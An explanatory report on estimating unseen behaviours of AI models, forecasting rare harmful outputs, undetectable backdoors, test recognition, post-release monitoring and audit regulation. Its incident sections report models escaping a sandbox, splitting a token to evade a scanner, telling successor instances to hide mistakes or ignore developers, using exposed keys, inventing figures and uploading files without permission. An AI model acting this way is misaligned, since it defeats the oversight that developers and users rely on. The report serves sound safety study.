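The reason is that if we set aside one observation, its kind is missing from the rest of the sample exactly when that observation is a singleton. If we do this for each observation in turn, a share f₁/n of them would be new to someone who had seen all the others, so the next observation should be new about as often.

In an invented example, an auditor draws 10,000 answers at random from a chatbot's logs and sorts them by what, if anything, is odd about them.

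| Kind of answer | Number of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing odd | 9,940 |
| Makes up the user's name | 25 |
| Switches language | 14 |
| Claims to have run code | 9 |
| Two other kinds, seen twice each | 4 |
| Eight other kinds, seen once each | 8 |

The estimate is 8/10,000, or 0.08%. If the chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, about 8,000 of them show a kind of behaviour that isn't in the table. The estimate doesn't show whether those 8,000 answers share a few behaviours or show thousands of different ones, or whether any are harmful. It is also rough, because another sample of the same size could easily contain four singletons or thirteen.

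Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied this method to fuzzing. Ecologists use similar statistics to estimate how many species they haven't yet found, and Böhme treats the different things a program can do, such as the paths an input can take through its code, as species. If a fuzzer has found no errors, the first error would count as a new species, so the next input is no more likely to expose an error than to reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new species as an upper bound on the chance of finding an error. The framework can also extrapolate to a longer campaign, which helps a tester decide whether to continue.

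*STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. For 10,000 observations, this guarantees a typical error of less than one percentage point, which is reassuring if the estimate is 20% but too loose to be much use if it is 0.08%.

In 2025, researchers used related statistics to estimate the knowledge stored in language models. For example, if someone repeatedly asks a model to name theorems and many names come up only once, the model can probably name many others.

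The method is harder to use for an inventory, because someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Code has definite units, such as branches and paths, but with a chatbot one auditor might count answers in Russian and answers in Thai as two kinds, while another might count them as one. Finer categories produce more singletons and a higher estimate. If every answer counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. An auditor should fix the categories before counting and publish them with the result. A behaviour that the auditor doesn't recognise as odd goes into the first row of the table and never affects the estimate.

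The observations also have to be random draws from the same source. WeirdChat's 1,300-odd patterns can't be used this way, because how often each one turned up depended on where the search was directed.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from a small test

A yes-or-no test discards useful information. Two prompts might both produce no dangerous instructions on the first try, even though one would produce them once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that haven't yet happened.

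They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They measure it for a few hundred queries and convert each value into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

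where a is negative. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the expected top score by the same amount, and the forecast consists of extending the line.

Every tenfold increase divides −ln p by a constant factor, where p is the probability for the worst query. The numbers in this table are invented and assume a factor of 1.5.

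| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is that a million queries would probably include one that triggers the unwanted behaviour about once in every 15 tries.

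The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the largest values in samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They justify the choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and they test it by experiment.

For the main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with what happened in much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the measurements instead of using only the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

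| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one answer contains the target text | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

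The third row of the table matters even when no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers, usually 100 per query, and checked each one for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. This is accurate enough for a useful warning but not for a safety guarantee.

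The larger sets contained at most a few hundred thousand queries, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives in a day, so nobody has checked whether the line stays straight up to a billion. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, which wouldn't hold for an attacker who learns from each failure. Because the line depends on ten measurements, another sample of queries could give a noticeably different forecast. The method doesn't yet include error bars, so a developer should repeat it on several samples before relying on it.

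### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Forecasting from near misses works only if there are near misses to measure. A model with a planted backdoor may behave normally on every input that lacks the exact trigger, so even a very large sample may contain no trace of the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some circumstances no practical test can find such a backdoor.

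Their theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. A dishonest company trains the classifier for a bank and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can make a slight change to any application that reverses the decision. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

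|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible.

The test D outputs 1 to flag a classifier as backdoored, and it flags a classifier without a backdoor almost exactly as often as one with a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The first theorem covers auditors with black-box access. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This assumption is unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. If it holds, a dishonest trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to a classifier produced by any training method. An auditor without the key can't feasibly find even one input for which the backdoored classifier and the original give different outputs.

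The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer and a random first set of weights. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem to design codes that should resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple type of network, assuming that a different problem is hard.

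For a model from an untrusted trainer, the first theorem rules out any black-box test guaranteed to find every backdoor. More prompts, a better judge or a more capable investigator agent can't change that, as long as the auditor's computing power is limited. The theorems also imply that auditors can't certify a classifier as robust to small changes in its input by examination alone, because a backdoored classifier can look the same as a robust one.

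The theorems don't show that all backdoors are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found planted triggers in real language models because those models had memorised their poisoned examples, and a less careful attacker will leave such clues. The black-box theorem doesn't cover auditors who can read the weights. The white-box theorem does, but only for simple networks with random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Neither theorem shows whether anyone can hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model after ordinary training.

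They also have little bearing on behaviours that arise by accident, such as GPT-5.1's goblins, because nobody used a secret key to hide them. Measurements of how often a model misbehaves in normal use remain valid, because a backdoor is undetectable only if ordinary inputs almost never trigger it.

An auditor can check the training process instead of the finished model. Cryptographic methods can prove that a company ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data, though producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. The proof helps only if the client already knows which procedure and data to specify, and clients often hire the company because they lack that expertise.

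Further training by the client may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary gradient-based training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor that depends on small changes, but only if the client knows roughly how large those changes are. A client who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a second, independent check before the bank pays out a large loan.

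## What does use after release reveal that testing misses?

Statistical limits such as the rule of three hold only for the kind of use an auditor sampled. After release, people use a model in ways nobody sampled, and so often that even very rare behaviours can turn up every day.

Tasks also get longer after release. An agent that works for hours meets more obstacles than a chatbot that answers once, and has more chances to get round them in ways its user wouldn't want. Companies connect models to databases, email and other tools that the testers didn't have. A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

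### How often a model recognises a test

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured recognition directly by giving GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. A separate monitor checked for metagaming, which is reasoning about who is overseeing the model and what they want. "Replayed" conversations are real ones in which the model under test writes a new final answer.

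| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics benchmark | 99.93% | 1.46% |

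The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the AIME records as tests but seldom reasoned about oversight in them. The high metagaming rates on tests for scheming and cheating are more worrying, because those tests are meant to show what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests.

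### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI replays conversations in a method it calls deployment simulation. The developer takes recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. Other models grade the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new ones. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real traffic to check the simulation's forecast.

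Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If the forecast rate is r̂ and the real rate is r, the error is

max(r̂/r, r/r̂),

so forecasts of half and double the real rate both have an error of 2. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change. It was right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven.

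The results for GPT-5.4 were weaker when compared with a simple baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they used a software improvement made after GPT-5.4's release, so a developer could not have produced exactly these forecasts before release.

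The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

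Calculator hacking was also the simulation's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found it, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. But finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the search would catch others.

Replaying conversations has limits that more computing power won't remove. The data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Because the older model wrote the earlier turns, replay may miss a fault that develops over several of the new model's own answers. However, preliminary experiments with longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10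 million answers a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 50 times daily.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things, and an unreleased model acting on live systems during a test might do the damage the test was meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using the original record, a copy of the code from that date and examples of past tool responses. They showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these materials and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

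### Reading conversations for signs of trouble

After release, a developer can search users' conversations with the model. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method in which a judge model identifies ChatGPT conversations where the user becomes more upset or annoyed, then assesses whether something the assistant did could be the cause. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models.

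In one case, ChatGPT replied that it would work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before it replied that it couldn't do the work. In another case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the code deleted whole rows. That code might have passed a test, because the request was ambiguous and the mistake became clear only when the user ran it.

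This search can find faults that nobody listed in advance, but only in conversations where the user was unhappy. People liked the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update, so many of those conversations might never have reached the judge. A developer could check for this by having the judge also read a random sample of conversations.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio reports patterns across many conversations instead of showing individual ones. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledge that Clio can't determine for certain what a user intended. They also warn that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, whose users and capabilities differ. For an inventory, summaries like Clio's can show what people use a model for, which helps testers choose realistic prompts. They are less suited to documenting a rare fault,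 because an auditor needs the exact exchange.

### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

OpenAI began to look for verbal tics in GPT-5.1 after users complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar. The model's use of goblins in metaphors had not shown up as a falling test score or an odd training measurement, but a safety researcher had come across a few goblins and gremlins and asked for both words to be included in the search. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52% and use of "goblin" by more, though neither rise seemed alarming at the time.

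Mentions of creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in almost every conversation, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI then looked at which users were seeing the word, which led it to the Nerdy personality and the reward that favoured creature words. It withdrew the personality in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell.

Creature words became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. This time, employees noticed as soon as they tried the model in Codex. A search of GPT-5.5's training data showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

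Logs worked very well for measuring this behaviour and finding its source, but only after a person had suggested which word to count.

### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that existing tests had missed but staff found during limited, monitored use.

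One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access, but after an hour it found a weakness and submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

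Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. The weakness may have been there all along, but testing those models would not have revealed it. So a safeguard's success against one model is only weak evidence that it will stop a more persistent one.

In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them again when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

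OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI reran a small set of tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It then restored limited internal access.

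OpenAI rated every action that the safeguards missed as low-severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. An inventory should record what such a command could have done as well as what it did.

### The six incidents of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. Several concerned models in training or internal use, so they show what a company's own monitoring can find before customers are affected.

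| What the model did | Further details |
| --- | --- |
| Added unrelated instructions to summaries of its own work | 27 summaries, one of which told the next instance to ignore the developer's messages |
| Told its next instance to hide mistakes | Happened while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Used access keys that other people had exposed online | It still couldn't get the earnings figures it needed, so it invented them |
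| Uploaded files to the internet without permission | In one case, it already had the answer but wanted a source its browser could cite |
| Left messages for other agents in a software repository | Agents in separate training runs used them to improve their answers |
| Shared a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site | A faulty setup had stopped the agents from opening each other's files |

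Long-running agents write summaries that let a new instance continue the task, so an instruction hidden in a summary can affect everything that follows. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reports that one of the 27 told the model it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". OpenAI found no obvious reward that would explain these instructions.

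The shared repository affects failure-rate estimates as well as security. Auditors usually assume that runs are independent when they calculate these estimates, but runs are not independent when agents read each other's notes.

Monitoring was sometimes slow to detect incidents. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* ("OpenAI reveals six new AI safety incidents that raised risks"), the 27 summaries date from 18 July, and OpenAI discovered them on 9 August. The main incident with the exposed keys took ten days to discover. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May, almost four months before publication, as the discovery date for both that incident and the lake query, in which the model uploaded a file to have something to cite.

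OpenAI warns that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave. It did report that its monitor flagged instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference is encouraging, but the monitor would also flag fewer summaries if a model worded such instructions less openly.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out the new reporting procedure, which is meant to speed up disclosure. Any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public, though technical staff decide what happens next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A report covers what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the behaviour. OpenAI can publish before explaining or fixing it. Previously, the company often waited until it could combine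 several cases or include them in the documentation for a new model.

### Reports from users and outside researchers

Outside researchers had put pressure on OpenAI less than two weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and they didn't need OpenAI's logs because the site was public. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework.

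Users see effects that a developer's monitoring may miss, especially on the users' own computers. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases. The entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish a cause. Such reports also don't include the number of sessions without problems, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

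A flaw report can come earlier than an incident report, because a flaw is a condition that could lead to harm, even if it hasn't yet. But someone who finds a flaw may not know where to report it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that no central body receives reports and that each incident database uses its own criteria. Participants in their workshops were unsure whether to report odd model behaviour to the same place as a conventional security flaw.

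### The monitoring problems in NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It divides monitoring into six categories.

| What to monitor | Question | One of the problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check against are often missing, and gradual changes are hard to detect |
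| Operation | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Many users ignore surveys, and those who reply may be mostly unhappy |
| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of service |
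| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single case |

In every category, the company that makes a model may not know how its customers use it, and the customers can't see how it was trained. Contracts and privacy law can stop them from sharing logs. Companies also have little incentive to publish their failures, and human reviewers can't keep up with the volume.

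These findings come from published work and notes of participants' comments, so they identify obstacles but don't measure how common each one is. Many participants wanted practical guidance on what to measure and what to do after finding an anomaly. The goblin case illustrates the second need, because OpenAI had counted mentions of the creatures months before it looked for the cause.

### After the weights have been downloaded

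Nearly all the monitoring described above depends on requests passing through the developer's servers. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the prompts and answers stay there. The developer can't read them, measure how often a fault occurs, or pause a session that is going wrong. A company that hosts the model for others may keep logs, but they cover only its own customers.

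The remaining evidence is mostly what people choose to share, such as complaints, published transcripts and independent tests. Even then, the developer has to find out whether the fault is in the original weights or in a version that someone has finetuned or compressed.

Public conversations can partly replace the missing logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, with three of OpenAI's models. The average error in the forecast rates was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

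Anyone could do the same with an open-weight model, and could also read its written reasoning, which companies usually hide in hosted models. But the conversations are old and provide little evidence about agents that use tools, and the researchers have checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT traffic. For most open-weight models, nobody has the real-world rates needed to check a forecast.

If such a test reveals a fault, the developer can publish a warning and corrected weights, but cannot reliably tell how many people are still running the faulty version.

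## What can regulators and outside auditors demand?

An outside auditor can examine only what a developer agrees to show or is legally required to hand over. Anyone with an account can rerun a prompt, but some of the methods described so far require the weights or the training records.

### How much access does an audit need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than send a model inputs and see its outputs. Black-box auditors can try only some of the possible inputs, so their conclusions depend on their guess about which ones matter. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

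| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, searches for prompts, simulated conversations |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Detection of small updates, searches guided by probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | Probes, finetuning, searches guided by the model's internals |
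| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results | Tracing a behaviour to its cause, choosing better tests |

They argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Black-box tests can find examples of this, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. With access to the activations, the auditor can try to train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If this fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, so it probably isn't adapting its answers to it. But a capable model is likely to represent something so obvious, and the test would then be inconclusive, because the model may represent a user's politics without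 using them in its answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests examine the system as people would use it, can be reused on any model, and carry less risk of a leak. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it may appear, since they accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

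Later experiments support different kinds of access for different purposes. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones, but tools such as prefilling need more control over the prompt than many hosted chat services allow. Black-box access through an ordinary chat window would therefore have been much less useful. In the 2025 auditing game, only the team without training data failed, which is weak evidence for outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, and weaker evidence for access to weights.

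The strongest argument for giving auditors access to weights, or at least permission to finetune, comes from AISI's sandbagging game, where training on a single worked example restored hidden abilities. Auditors looking for odd behaviours should therefore ask first for unfiltered access with few restrictions on prompting, but they also need to be able to train the model if they want to report that it lacks a dangerous capability.

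Developers worry that deeper access will let someone steal the weights. They could run the auditor's programs on their own servers and return only the results, but Casper and colleagues warn that some results, such as the weights multiplied by a neuron's inputs, might let someone reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluations but consider them unfeasible for now. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial by Anthropic and AISI that used secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that protect both the model and the auditor's tests. So far, the trial has covered only small models that aren't in commercial use.

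### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. Its 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and might gain work from such a scheme.

The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Under the proposal's eight design principles, audits should cover all four risks, examine the whole company, state their level of assurance, and give auditors deep but secure access. They should also involve independent experts, continue after the first report, use rigorous methods, and communicate their results clearly.

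Examining the whole company helps because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a company's main chatbot while employees use a riskier model with wider permissions. A company might also change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, or combine components that are safe separately but not together.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

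| Level | Time and access | Example of a possible conclusion | What the audit could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, with black-box access to several versions and the option of turning filters off | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | The company's capability tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and secret training runs |
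| AAL-3 | Years, with white-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tries to cheat | New methods of evasion, and tampering in the hardware supply chain |

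The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither is feasible yet.

These levels describe how far a reader can trust a conclusion, not how much of a model's behaviour anyone has examined. A company could pass the AAL-4 check on computing power and still have a model with many undocumented functions. The AAL-1 example has the same weakness as any report of "capability not found", because it gives the time spent but not the harness, the token budget or the prompts. An auditor could easily add these details. The proposal does let auditors choose their own tests and, from AAL-3, investigate any area of concern, so they could search for behaviours that the company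 hasn't listed.

Each audit certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would automatically lapse or be downgraded after a material change. New releases and serious incidents would trigger reviews, and software would monitor for smaller changes. However, nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should count as material and require a new audit.

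If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. But the company could decline to be audited at all unless a law, an insurer or a customer required it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

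Providers must document their models, keep the documentation up to date, and supply information to authorities and to companies that build on the models. The documentation covers how the provider tested the model and what the tests found, so it can meet the legal requirements and still omit a behaviour that nobody tested for.

*Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and attack them in tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. A systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could do widespread harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The legal definition is wider than these examples, so a provider must also look for unlisted behaviours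 that could cause harm on that scale, but not for harmless quirks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring an open search. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours in their evaluations of systemic risk. They also agree to update their safety report if something such as further training or access to new tools undermines its conclusions. The duty to update the report applies only after a company notices that a change matters.

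### The Commission's powers

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Providers risk a fine if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

If that information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

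The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the weights, the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, which would stop the provider from learning the test questions and preparing for them next time. The regulation doesn't list training data as part of this access, so investigators tracing a behaviour to its cause would probably also need an Article 91 request.

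*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request compliance with the documentation rules, measures to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, and the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, which an update could cause.

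The Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal refer to AI systems, while Article 93 refers to models. *Article 3*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. It defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

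A provider can recall a hosted model by switching it off, but it can only ask people to delete open weights they have downloaded. The words "aiming to achieve" in the definition suggest that an unsuccessful attempt could still count as a recall, even if faulty copies stay in use. Both definitions concern whole systems, so if only one function is faulty, the Commission might do better to request a measure that corrects that function.

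### What the EU has done since August 2026

In May 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce these powers and relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reported that the Commission was also building secure environments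 to test models itself.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents") quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe.

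A behavioural inventory would contain the answers to these questions. They are still requests for information, the mildest of the Commission's powers. Virkkunen said investigations were possible but that information requests always come first.

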